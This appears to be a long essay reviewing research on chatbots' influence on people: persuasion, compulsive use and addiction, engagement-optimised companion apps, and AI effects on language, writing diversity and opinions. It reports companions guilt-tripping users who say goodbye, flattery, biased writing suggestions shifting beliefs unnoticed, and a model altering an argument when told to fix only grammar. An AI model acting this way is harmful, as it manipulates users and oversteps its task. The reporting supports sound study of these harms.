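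Trust can also come from experience. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant tried to talk people out of answers they were confident about. When participants received feedback, an assistant that had been helpful in earlier rounds was more persuasive than an unhelpful one, even though it was now arguing for a false answer. It is sensible to listen to an adviser with a good record, so an assistant could gain influence over someone who feels no affection for it.

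The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to showing that a long relationship with a chatbot can change people's opinions. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people's belief that AI systems are really conscious was 4.9 points higher than after a month with a cold one, although most still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no clear effect. But the relationship-seeking versions claimed to have feelings and experiences, and participants may have taken those claims as evidence. The result doesn't show that attachment would have made them accept a claim about taxes or immigration.

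Researchers could test this by combining that trial with the persuasion experiments. They would randomly assign people a warm or a neutral chatbot for several weeks, then have half of each group discuss a policy with it and the other half discuss something unrelated. With invented numbers, if the policy discussion shifted opinions by 8 points in the neutral group and 11 in the warm group, the relationship would have added 3 points. A better version would also have some people in each group hear the same argument from an unfamiliar chatbot. If the extra 3 points disappeared for them, the added influence would come from the familiar chatbot, not from a general trust in AI.

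Attachment could also increase influence by making conversations more frequent, even if each one is no more persuasive. Suppose a conversation shifts someone's view by 1 point, 40 percent of the shift remains after a month, and repeated shifts add up. With one such conversation a month, the total shift would level off at about 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 points, measured just after the latest conversation. With one a week, about 80 percent of the shift would remain from one conversation to the next, and the total would level off at about 4.9 points. Nobody has shown that shifts add up this way, and people may tire of a chatbot that keeps bringing up politics.

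## Compulsive use and the question of addiction

The New York Times essay warned that AI could exploit people's addictions as well as their biases. Behavioural addiction means repeatedly losing control over an activity and continuing despite the harm it does. A person can therefore talk to a chatbot every evening, and even love it, without being addicted.

### What counts as an addiction

Researchers who study chatbots usually start from six components of addiction that the British psychologist Mark Griffiths described in 2005:

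- salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts
- mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel
- tolerance: the person needs more of it for the same effect
- withdrawal: the person feels bad without it
- conflict: it interferes with work, relationships or other activities
- relapse: the person tries to cut down and fails

Psychiatric manuals set stricter criteria. In the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association lists internet gaming disorder as a proposed disorder that needs more research. It requires at least five of nine criteria, such as lying about how much one plays, within 12 months. In the ICD-11, the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder when a person has lost control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other activities, and continues despite negative consequences, usually for at least 12 months.

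Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that neither manual lists chatbot addiction and that researchers have no agreed definition of it. Both manuals are older than ChatGPT, so the omission is only weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

Hours of use alone can't distinguish addiction from heavy use, habit or dependence. A translator who works with a chatbot for six hours a day and closes it at five is a heavy user. A man who opens one with his morning coffee, but hardly notices when it is down, has a habit. A widow who gets upset whenever her companion app fails, but who sleeps well and sees her friends, depends on it. A student may well be addicted if he has deleted the app four times, reinstalled it each time, and is failing his course because he writes stories with it until four in the morning. He could easily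 spend fewer hours a day on it than the translator.

Salience and mood modification can also occur in someone who has just fallen in love or is absorbed in a good novel, so conflict and relapse are better signs that enthusiasm has become addiction.

### Why people might find it hard to stop

One proposed mechanism is the variable reward, which also keeps people at slot machines. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a dull reply or a delightful one, and many apps let users ask for another version. If, say, one reply in five is delightful, the chance that the next one will be is always 20 percent, however many dull replies came before, so there is never an obvious moment to give up. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that lists such rewards among the features that weaken people's control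 over their use of online technology. The comparison between chatbots and slot machines is still mostly an analogy.

Chatbots also provide social approval without the effort that friendship takes, partly because training on users' ratings encourages flattery. In their survey of young adults, Milton and colleagues asked how 15 design features affected people's use. Only one, the chatbot's validation of users' thoughts and feelings, clearly separated those who considered themselves dependent from the rest. The dependent group typically said validation somewhat increased their use, while the others said it had no effect. However, people don't always know what keeps them using a product.

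Unlike a novel or a conversation with a friend, role-play with a chatbot has no natural end. Users can restart a story, change its direction or run several versions at once. Shen and colleagues call this the "AI Genie" phenomenon, meaning that users get exactly what they want with almost no effort. One user they quote kept thinking about how to continue countless stories.

### What companies optimise

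All of this could happen without anyone planning it, but companies may have a reason to encourage it. De Freitas argues that companion apps typically earn money from engagement and therefore have an incentive to discourage users from leaving. This argument is based on business models and doesn't show what the engineers optimise.

Chai Research, which makes a companion app with millions of users, has published more direct evidence. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), its researchers trained a reward model on signs of engagement in users' conversations, then used it to reject low-scoring draft replies. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar method to make chatbots more persuasive. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and retention (the share of users who come back) rose by more than 30 percent. Users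 may have talked longer because the conversations were better, but a system trained this way can't distinguish an absorbed user from one who can't stop.

OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in August 2025 that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, although it did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. That November, the New York Times reported on an internal memo that set a target of 5 percent more daily users by year's end. A company can meet such a target by making its chatbot either more useful or harder to stop using.

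### Guilt at the goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the app a chance to keep them talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and two co-authors first measured how common this is by searching conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" (got to go). They found a farewell in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, one of the earliest chatbots of its kind, and in about 12 percent of conversations in each of two sets from newer companions. More than half of the longest conversations contained one.

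The team then audited six popular companion apps: PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and the team classified the companion's reply. Across 1,200 farewells, 37 percent of the replies contained a manipulative tactic. In some, the companion tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. In others, it played on a fear of missing out, for example by mentioning a new selfie. In a few, it described grabbing the user's wrist.

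The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but a language model wrote them after a very short chat, and long-standing users may get different answers. If 12 percent of conversations contain a goodbye and 37 percent of goodbyes get a manipulative answer, a typical user would encounter these tactics in about 4 percent of conversations. People who have long conversations would encounter them more often, since they say goodbye more.

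Five of the six apps used such tactics, according to De Freitas's later review. The exception, a wellness app called Flourish, shows that a companion app can let users leave without them. Its owner is a public benefit corporation, a type of company legally required to weigh the public good as well as profit. The audit can't show whether the other five companies wanted their apps to behave this way, because a model could also learn to do so from romantic fiction or users' ratings. But any of those companies could have run the same audit on its own app and removed the tactics.

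The team measured the effect on people in four experiments, using controlled chats with a total of 3,300 American adults. Manipulative answers increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that users stayed on the apps longer, exchanged more messages and used more words. The 14-fold figure comes from the experiments, not the apps' usage records, and is the largest of several increases. People also normally do very little after saying goodbye, so a large multiple can still be a small number of messages. For example, if they sent a hypothetical average of 0.25 messages after an ordinary answer to their goodbye, 14 times as many would be 3.5.

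People stayed out of curiosity or to answer back in anger at the pressure, not because they were enjoying themselves. *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026), a summary of the research, reports that curiosity kept fewer people in the chat when they suspected manipulation. In the last experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the companion was needy or coercive. A company might keep the tactic if it tracks minutes per conversation but drop it if it tracks subscribers after a year.

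A few extra messages after a goodbye are not an addiction, but De Freitas suggests how the tactic could do more harm to someone with a real bond to a companion. A companion that acts hurt appeals to the user's urge to look after others, so leaving means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. These experiments can't confirm his prediction that such appeals will work better on more attached users, because they recruited from the general public.

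### People who say they are addicted

Shen and colleagues collected posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, written up to April 2025, and analysed 334 in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. They sorted most of these into three types. In 125 cases, people had become absorbed in role-play and often preferred their stories to their lives. In 86, they had formed a strong bond with a companion. In 13, they compulsively asked questions, often telling themselves that this was productive.

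Symptoms appeared in 197 of the entries. Of these, 55 percent described preoccupation with the chatbot, 32 percent conflict with other parts of life, 23 percent failed attempts to cut down, and 19 percent bad feelings when the person couldn't use it. One person repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app, and wrote that doing anything else made their chest hurt. Some people came to open more chats at once or use chatbots for more purposes, but the researchers did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more hours.

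The accounts also describe attempts to stop. Breaking the habit, for instance by deleting the app, helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Replacing the chatbot with a hobby or a similar activity, such as drawing or writing their own stories, worked better for role-players, helping in 18 of 19 accounts. Spending more time with other people helped all four companion users who reported on it, but none of the three role-players. These numbers are far too small to base a treatment on, but they suggest that lonely companion users and compulsive role-players may need different help.

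Shen and colleagues take the stories as evidence that chatbot addiction exists. Critics they cite, including the psychologist Joël Billieux, have argued that there is too little evidence of harm or of people failing to function. Some of the stories describe neglected schoolwork and repeated failures to quit, which partly addresses that objection. But the stories can't show how common such cases are, because the team searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession" and so found people who already thought of themselves that way. They also can't show that the chatbot was the cause. In 22 of the role-play cases, people mentioned maladaptive daydreaming (fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life), and some had struggled with it before they found chatbots.

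In April 2026, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues published a much larger analysis, *Frictionless Love*. They gathered 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and used a language model to extract 8,207 descriptions of interactions. The model then classified each description by the companion's role, such as friend, romantic partner or coach, and by whether the text contained signs of addiction based on Griffiths's components.

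Using the chatbot to change one's mood was the most common sign. A lasting hold on the user's thoughts and routines appeared in 32 percent of interactions with companions in the role of soulmate and 29 percent with those in the role of romantic partner. Disruption of daily life was more common with coaches (25 percent) and guardians (19 percent), which is some evidence against the view that romance is the main danger.

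This doesn't show that an AI coach is more disruptive than an AI lover, because people often look for a coach when their work or relationships are already in trouble, and they are likely to mention that trouble when they write about the coach. Reddit users who post about their companions are more involved than most companion users, and the team analysed only popular posts from the largest community. Agarwal and colleagues say that finding causes would require studies that follow people over time.

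The signs of addiction are also very broad. In one post, a user sent her companion a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work. The researchers present this as an example of two signs, mood modification and salience. Most people who have texted someone they were attracted to would meet that standard. When human annotators checked a sample of 40 interactions, they agreed with the model on 80 percent of the addiction signs. This shows only that people and the model applied the definitions in much the same way, since neither could tell whether the user was able to stop.

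### Word games and a companion

An experiment can avoid the problem of studying only people who sought out a companion. In the 21-day trial mentioned earlier, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use the companion Replika or play New York Times word games such as Wordle. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day on their task, sent in screenshots as proof and earned bonuses for regular use. Both groups did their task about 6.6 days a week.

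Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Forty of the word-game players (62 percent) said they had kept playing after the trial, compared with 14 of the Replika users (22 percent) who had kept using the app. At the time of the survey, 26 people were still playing the games and six were still using Replika. Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that the companion would be no more habit-forming than the games, and it was much less so.

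This is good evidence that companion apps don't hook most people who try them. Replika was also among the apps that De Freitas's team found using manipulative goodbyes. Those messages may affect people in the moment, but they did not keep most of these users coming back.

But the trial measured habit, which can be harmless, as a daily Wordle habit is. The participants had not sought out a companion, and the researchers had asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept the conversations shallow. And 65 people are too few to rule out a rare problem. If 1 percent of new users became addicted to Replika, there would be about a 52 percent chance (0.99^65) that nobody in a group of this size was affected.

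After one and two weeks, the Replika group also reported a stronger wish for company and support than the players did, about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a five-point scale. The difference was gone by day 21. The trial doesn't show whether a stronger wish for company led people to their friends or back to the app.

### What people mean by "dependent"

Estimates of how many people are addicted usually come from questionnaires, but a survey by Milton and colleagues shows that these can match people's own accounts poorly. In the summer of 2025, they questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Yet even this group's overall scores on the existing scales for dependence and problematic use were on the "disagree" side. When asked whether they could not bear to lose access to chatbots, people in this group typically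 chose the strongest possible disagreement.

One group used chatbots several times a day and the other several times a week, but the length of their sessions did not clearly differ. A warning based on long sessions could therefore miss many people who feel dependent.

Their written answers explain much of the mismatch. To these young adults, dependence mostly meant turning to a chatbot first for almost everything, and letting it do their coursework or make their decisions. One programmer, who now mostly reviewed code written by a chatbot, felt their own skills fading. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for reasons to do with companionship.

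Milton and colleagues see the low scores as a sign that the scales miss part of the problem. They are right if the aim is to find people who are losing skills or confidence. But the scores may also be correct, because a student can depend on a chatbot for essays the way many adults depend on a calculator for long division, without craving or loss of control. This dependence could still seriously harm the student's education, but it would be a different harm from addiction, and treating it as an addiction might not help.

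Questionnaires can also classify people as addicted when they are not. In 2021, the psychologist Liam Satchell and colleagues rewrote a social media addiction scale to ask about spending time with friends. Under the usual scoring rules, more than two thirds of participants were classified as addicted to spending time with friends.

### What a prevalence study would need

A convincing estimate of how many people are addicted to chatbots would need a random sample of the population instead of Reddit posts or paid volunteers. The researchers would define addiction in advance. Following the diagnostic manuals, they could require that a person has lost control over their use and that this has seriously harmed their work, health or relationships for many months.

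Even a fairly accurate questionnaire would overstate how common a rare condition is. Suppose that 1 percent of people are addicted, and that the questionnaire flags 90 percent of them but also 5 percent of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 90 of the 100 who are addicted and 495 of the other 9,900. The study would report a rate of almost 6 percent, and about 85 percent of the people it flagged would not be addicted. Clinicians would therefore have to interview people with high scores and a random sample of those with low scores, preferably without knowing their scores. They would also need to check whether depression or another disorder better explained each case.

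The sample would have to be large. If the true rate were 1 percent, estimates from 1,000 interviews would typically range from 0.4 to 1.6 percent by chance alone. With 10,000 interviews, the range would be 0.8 to 1.2 percent. The researchers would also want to ask participants for their usage records, because people misjudge how long they spend on their phones.

Researchers would also have to follow people for a year or more, because a month of heavy use of a new app may end on its own. They should ask about gaming and social media as well, because if most people with a chatbot problem previously had the same problem with games, the total number of addicted people might hardly have changed.

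## Effects on language, stories and expressed opinions

A chatbot can affect people who never use one, because other people publish what it writes. Suppose the owner of a guesthouse has a chatbot write a page about the local beaches for her website. She writes the history of the house herself but asks the chatbot to polish it. When she reviews a restaurant, her phone suggests the next few words as she types, and she ends up praising the service more than she meant to. A year later, she describes the village in conversation as "vibrant", a word she never used to say.

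A model can therefore write a text, edit one, change what people say while they write with it, or change how they talk when they aren't using software. Harari predicts that most of the words in our minds will soon originate in a machine. That depends on more than the amount of generated text, because the page about beaches has no effect on anyone's mind if nobody reads it. The restaurant review is closer to what he fears, because the owner has published an opinion she didn't quite hold.

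### Counting excess words

Readers can't reliably tell whether a chatbot polished a particular text, but some words become noticeably more common when thousands of authors use chatbots. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) looked for such words in 14 million abstracts (summaries) of biomedical papers. They adapted their method from studies of excess deaths during the pandemic. They used each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 to project how many abstracts would contain it in 2024, then compared that with the actual number.

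In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many scientific abstracts as expected. Earlier, words such as "Zika" and "remdesivir" became common because scientists were studying a new virus or drug. But the words that surged in 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that suit any subject, such as "showcasing" and "crucial", so a change in what scientists studied would not explain their rise.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, show how to get from excess words to the share of authors who used AI. In December 2025, 50 percent of abstracts in their collection contained the word "these", while the trend from 2018 to 2022 pointed to 33 percent. If s is the share of abstracts that someone wrote or edited with AI, then

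observed frequency = (1 − s) × (frequency in human texts) + s × (frequency in AI-assisted texts)

which gives

s = (observed − human) / (AI-assisted − human)

Nobody knows what proportion of AI-assisted abstracts contain "these". If all of them do, the AI-assisted share s is 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent. If only 60 percent do, s is 0.17/0.27, or about 63 percent. Counting this one word therefore gives only a minimum for s. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the share more closely by counting texts that contained at least one of many marker words, since nearly every AI-assisted text should contain one. In simulations, their estimates were within two percentage points of the true share.

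One study found signs of AI in 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers from December 2025. Earlier estimates were much lower, partly because the older method gives only a minimum. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that Kobak and colleagues first put the minimum for 2024 abstracts at 10 percent and later at 13.5 percent. The new method gives 31 percent for the same year, though for a somewhat different collection of papers. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used the older method and got 26.9 percent for 2025 abstracts in its field.

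One edited paragraph is enough for a paper to count toward the 89 percent, so the figure doesn't mean that machines write most of the medical literature. In random passages of 255 words, the share was 68 percent for the discussion of results and 32 percent for the description of methods. For 2025 as a whole, the share was 37 percent for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72 percent for papers from elsewhere, so many authors were probably using a chatbot as a translator or language editor.

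The main source of error is the projection. The method wrongly counts scientists as AI users if they picked up "crucial" from reading AI-assisted papers, and it misses AI users who delete "delve" because it looks suspicious. A list of such marker words also soon goes out of date. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, studied 1.25 million articles from one publisher and found that some marker words became less common between 2024 and 2025 while others kept rising.

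An invented example shows how much a wrong projection would change the estimate. Suppose 95 percent of papers contain a marker word and the projection for human writing is 50 percent. The estimate is then 0.45/0.50, or 90 percent. If humans had raised their own use to 70 percent, the right answer would be 0.25/0.30, or 83 percent. The conclusion that most papers show signs of AI would still hold. That conclusion is also consistent with a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70 percent of researchers said they used AI to help with writing.

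Other teams have a model write sample texts and measure how often the marker words appear in them, which avoids the need for a minimum. Liang, Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to 1.1 million papers in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025) and found that language model use grew fastest in computer science. The result depends heavily on which model writes the samples and the instructions it gets. Two such studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 18 and 35 percent.

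### Websites and newspapers

To measure AI-generated text across the web as a whole, researchers mostly rely on detectors, which are programs trained to recognise it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detectors on 5.1 million pages that were online at some point between 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that by the end of that period, 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited.

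Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the share of pages they flag is

(true share × detection rate) + (1 − true share) × (false alarm rate)

In an invented example, a detector flags 27 percent of pages, catches 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 5 percent of human text. The true share of AI pages is then (0.27 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 26 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, in which the error rates could differ by language, length and type of site. Their corrected estimates for 2019, when there was hardly any AI text, still range from 0.8 to 4.9 percent depending on the group of sites, but errors of that size can't explain a rise to 24 percent.

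The share of web pages containing AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. But most of the growth comes from sites that few others link to, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville or a German hair salon. AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages in the least connected group of sites and 11.6 percent in the most connected, which includes Yahoo and the Internet Archive. If links are even a rough guide to readership, AI text makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what is on the web.

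*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure. By mid-2025, about 35 percent of newly published English-language websites were at least partly AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Both figures can be right, because old pages stay online for years and hold down the overall share. The researchers also tested six common fears about AI text and found statistical support for two, a narrower range of meanings and a more cheerful tone.

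*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025. A detector flagged about 9 percent as containing AI text, more often in small local papers and on topics such as the weather. In the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. AI text in opinion pieces matters more for public debate than a generated weather report, particularly because readers rarely find out. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5 percent of the authors had not disclosed any use of AI.

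### News in 34 languages

Nearly all of this research concerns English. In May 2026, Juzek's *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* extended it to news in languages from Afrikaans to Ukrainian. For each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, had it complete them, and compared its endings with the journalists' originals. In English, forms of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'.

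Juzek took the 20 words that the model overused most in each language and compared their frequency in news from 2020 and 2021 with news from 2023 and 2024. On average, they became 15.1 percent more frequent, while words that the model and the journalists had used equally often became 4.5 percent less frequent. The overused words became more frequent in 26 languages, including by 89 percent in Romanian, 71 percent in German and 25.5 percent in English. They became less frequent in eight, by as much as a third in Persian.

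The overused words also had similar meanings across languages. In 24 of the 34 languages, they included a verb meaning "emphasise" or "highlight". Juzek suggests that a model may apply preferences learned mainly from English to the nearest equivalents in other languages. If so, a single company's training choices could push dozens of languages in the same direction.

The evidence that this is already happening in the news is weaker. The collection consists of shuffled sentences that aren't labeled by outlet, and the mix of outlets changes from year to year. If the German part had come to include more business news, "innovative" would have become more common even without AI. The comparison words control for this only if their frequency depends on subject matter as much as that of words like "innovative". All 34 changes were statistically significant, including the eight declines, which shows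 that significance means little in samples this large. When Juzek used the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the average rise shrank to 9.9 percent. He describes the findings as correlational.

### Do people talk like chatbots?

Unscripted speech is better evidence than written text of whether people have absorbed a model's vocabulary, because a model may have written the text. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) analysed 22.1 million words from conversational podcasts about science and technology. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no clear change.

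An earlier study by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues went further and attributed a similar rise in academic speech to ChatGPT. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, describe its method as a synthetic control. To estimate the effect on "delve", for example, the researchers combine words whose use followed the same trend before ChatGPT, and use that combination to predict how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. The estimated effect is the difference between the predicted and actual frequencies.

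These designs rule out some explanations but can't fully separate imitation of AI from ordinary language change. If podcasters had begun to talk more about detailed investigations, "explore" should have risen along with "delve", so comparing synonyms helps to rule out a change of subject. But one word often becomes fashionable while its synonyms don't, and this happened long before computers. Juzek found that many of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, perhaps because the models had learned a style that was already gaining popularity. A synthetic control can allow for a steady trend, but not for another event that happened around the time of ChatGPT's release and affected the same words.

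Podcast guests may also have prepared with a chatbot and repeated its phrases an hour later, which is a much shallower influence than a lasting change in vocabulary. A better test would be to randomly give half the participants a chatbot and record everyone's everyday speech for several months. It would also help to know whether people adopt ideas along with the words, since saying "delve" instead of "dig" does not in itself reflect a change of opinion.

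### Better stories that are more alike

Homogenisation, a fall in the variety of texts or ideas across a group of people, is a larger cultural risk than a few fashionable words. The economists Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested for it in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, published in Science Advances in 2024. About 300 people wrote very short stories, some alone, some with the option of asking GPT-4 for one story idea, and others with the option of asking for up to five. Readers who didn't know which writers had been offered AI ideas gave the five-idea group's stories novelty ratings about 8 percent higher than those of people who worked alone. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories that drew on AI ideas were more similar to one another.

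To measure similarity, researchers use a program that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine of the angle between two lists. For lists of only two numbers, a and b, this is

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

If one story's embedding is (3, 4) and another's is (4, 3), both vectors have length 5 and their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A third story at (5, 0) has a similarity of 15/25, or 0.6, with the first. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Averaging the similarity over all pairs of stories gives a figure for the whole group. This average can show that one group's stories are closer together than another's, but not whether someone who read them all would find them repetitive.

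Both findings can be true. A writer with no idea for a plot benefits from a decent one and loses nothing if 50 strangers get a similar one, so only someone who reads all 51 stories would notice the loss of variety.

Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote argumentative essays with a chatbot-style model produced less diverse essays, and another in which people who brainstormed with a model had more similar ideas as a group, while each felt more productive. Lennart Meincke and colleagues at Wharton reanalysed brainstorming experiments in 2025 and also found less variety among ideas from people who had used ChatGPT. In a task to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine people independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

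AI can also make ideas more varied. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects after looking at earlier ideas, some of them from AI. When many of the examples came from AI, the group's ideas became more varied over time, though individual ideas were no more creative. The difference is probably that these participants saw AI ideas mixed with other people's, whereas a writer alone with a chatbot starts from whatever it suggests. AI's effect on variety therefore depends on whether it replaces a person's other sources of ideas or adds to them.

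### A drift towards Western styles

Homogenisation could also mean that one culture's way of writing displaces another's. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University tested this in 2025 with 118 people from India and the United States, who wrote about subjects such as food and festivals with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more time than the Indians and led the Indians to write in a more Western style. It is easy to reject a single suggestion, such as pizza as a favourite food, but harder to keep rejecting them in every sentence.

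National styles were gradually fading before chatbots, however. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained language models to guess authors' native languages from the abstracts of their English papers on computational linguistics. Random guessing among the eight groups would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The better model was right for 73 percent of abstracts from 2015 or earlier and 63 percent of those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, when machine translation was improving, and any further change after 2022 was small enough to be due to chance. When Utami and Sasano had recent chatbots rewrite the abstracts, the traces of the native language became much fainter, so heavier use of AI could well speed up the decline.

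Some large collections of published writing show no loss of variety. Kosch and colleagues analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. The vocabulary became more varied, and the prose had begun to get denser before authors could have used chatbots. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* compared online news from 2018 and 2024 and found more AI-style words in 2024 but no measurable fall in the variety of words.

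These results conflict with the story experiment less than they seem to. Measures of vocabulary usually count the different words in a stretch of text, which is a poor guide to how much authors differ from each other. If ten authors all add the same 20 unusual words to their papers, each paper's vocabulary gets richer but the papers become more alike. Kosch and colleagues also measured how many phrases the papers had in common. That number rose from 2021 but was back at its historical level in 2026, so any convergence at this conference seems to have been temporary. Computer scientists who know what AI prose looks like may be quicker than most people to edit it out.

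### How editing changes an argument

The studies so far provide little evidence on whether AI changes the point writers are making. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three ways.

In a randomised experiment, 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had no AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the second group used it lightly or not at all, while the other half had it write much of the essay. Neutral essays were 69 percent more common among these heavy users than among people without AI. The heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with them.

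The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the chatbot write for them, and they might have written a neutral essay anyway. As an invented example, suppose 30 percent of the essays written without AI were neutral, compared with 51 percent of those by heavy users. If light users wrote like people without AI, the neutral share for everyone with access would be about 40 percent. In an experiment of this size, a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance. A neutral essay also doesn't show that its writer has no opinion.

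The second part of the paper avoids the problem of self-selection. It uses 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, an expert's comments on each one, and the students' own revisions. The team gave the same drafts and comments to three chatbots, with instructions ranging from a general revision to grammar corrections only. The students made small changes that went in many directions. The chatbots made much larger changes, and the embeddings of their versions moved in roughly the same direction, whichever company had made the model. When asked for a general revision, the chatbots produced versions with 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns than the students' drafts. They also made the language more formal and often removed personal anecdotes.

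Language models could change a text's meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. One student concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh their drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready and dropped the "perhaps".

Some of the rewriting may have come from mixed instructions, since the expert's comments often asked for better evidence or clearer claims, but the changes tended to be even larger without the comments. A more serious limitation is that nobody could reject the edits. A student who read the new conclusion might well have restored the old one, so we can't tell from the study how often people catch such changes.

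The third part covers peer review, where wording has consequences. Other scientists review the papers that researchers submit to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, which prohibits reviewers from generating their reviews with AI. A detector nevertheless classified 21 percent of the 75,000 reviews for 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one human review and one AI-generated review, so that they could compare the two kinds of review on the same work.

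Human reviews were 58 percent more likely than AI-generated ones to criticise a paper for lack of clarity, while AI-generated reviews were 136 percent more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results. The AI-generated reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 for human reviews. The study's abstract exaggerates this gap, giving it as a full point.

A reviewer can have a chatbot write the comments and still choose the score, so the gap in scores may partly reflect the kind of reviewer who breaks this rule. Someone in a hurry, for example, may both use a chatbot and score more leniently. The difference in criteria is harder to explain that way, and it could affect research even if every score stayed the same. If reviewers stop complaining about unclear prose, authors have less reason to fix it. The study doesn't show whether the conference accepted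 different papers as a result.

### Suggestions that become opinions

If a model can change what people write, it might also change what they believe. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest continuations favouring one side. The suggestions shifted the arguments people made in their posts, and the opinions they stated in a survey afterwards had shifted in the same direction.

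This differs from the conversational persuasion in the election experiments, because nobody was arguing with the participants. Accepting a suggested phrase saves effort, but the person who accepts it has then made the argument in their own name. Psychologists have long known that people can come to believe a view by defending it. The suggestions may instead have worked like any other text, by informing people of arguments they hadn't considered.

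Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two larger experiments on issues such as the death penalty and whether people with criminal convictions should vote. Participants' attitudes again moved in the direction of the assistant's bias, which most of them didn't notice. Showing similar suggestions as a fixed list had less effect, so the act of writing with them seems to matter. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift.

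Both studies surveyed people shortly after they had written, so neither shows whether the new opinion lasted. When a conversation with a chatbot changes people's opinions, the change fades considerably within months. A change that comes from writing an argument might last longer because people remember their own words better, or it might fade just as fast because they never cared much about the subject. An assistant that makes the same kind of suggestion in every email would also have far more opportunities to influence the writer than the assistants in these experiments had.

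### Poems, novels and songs

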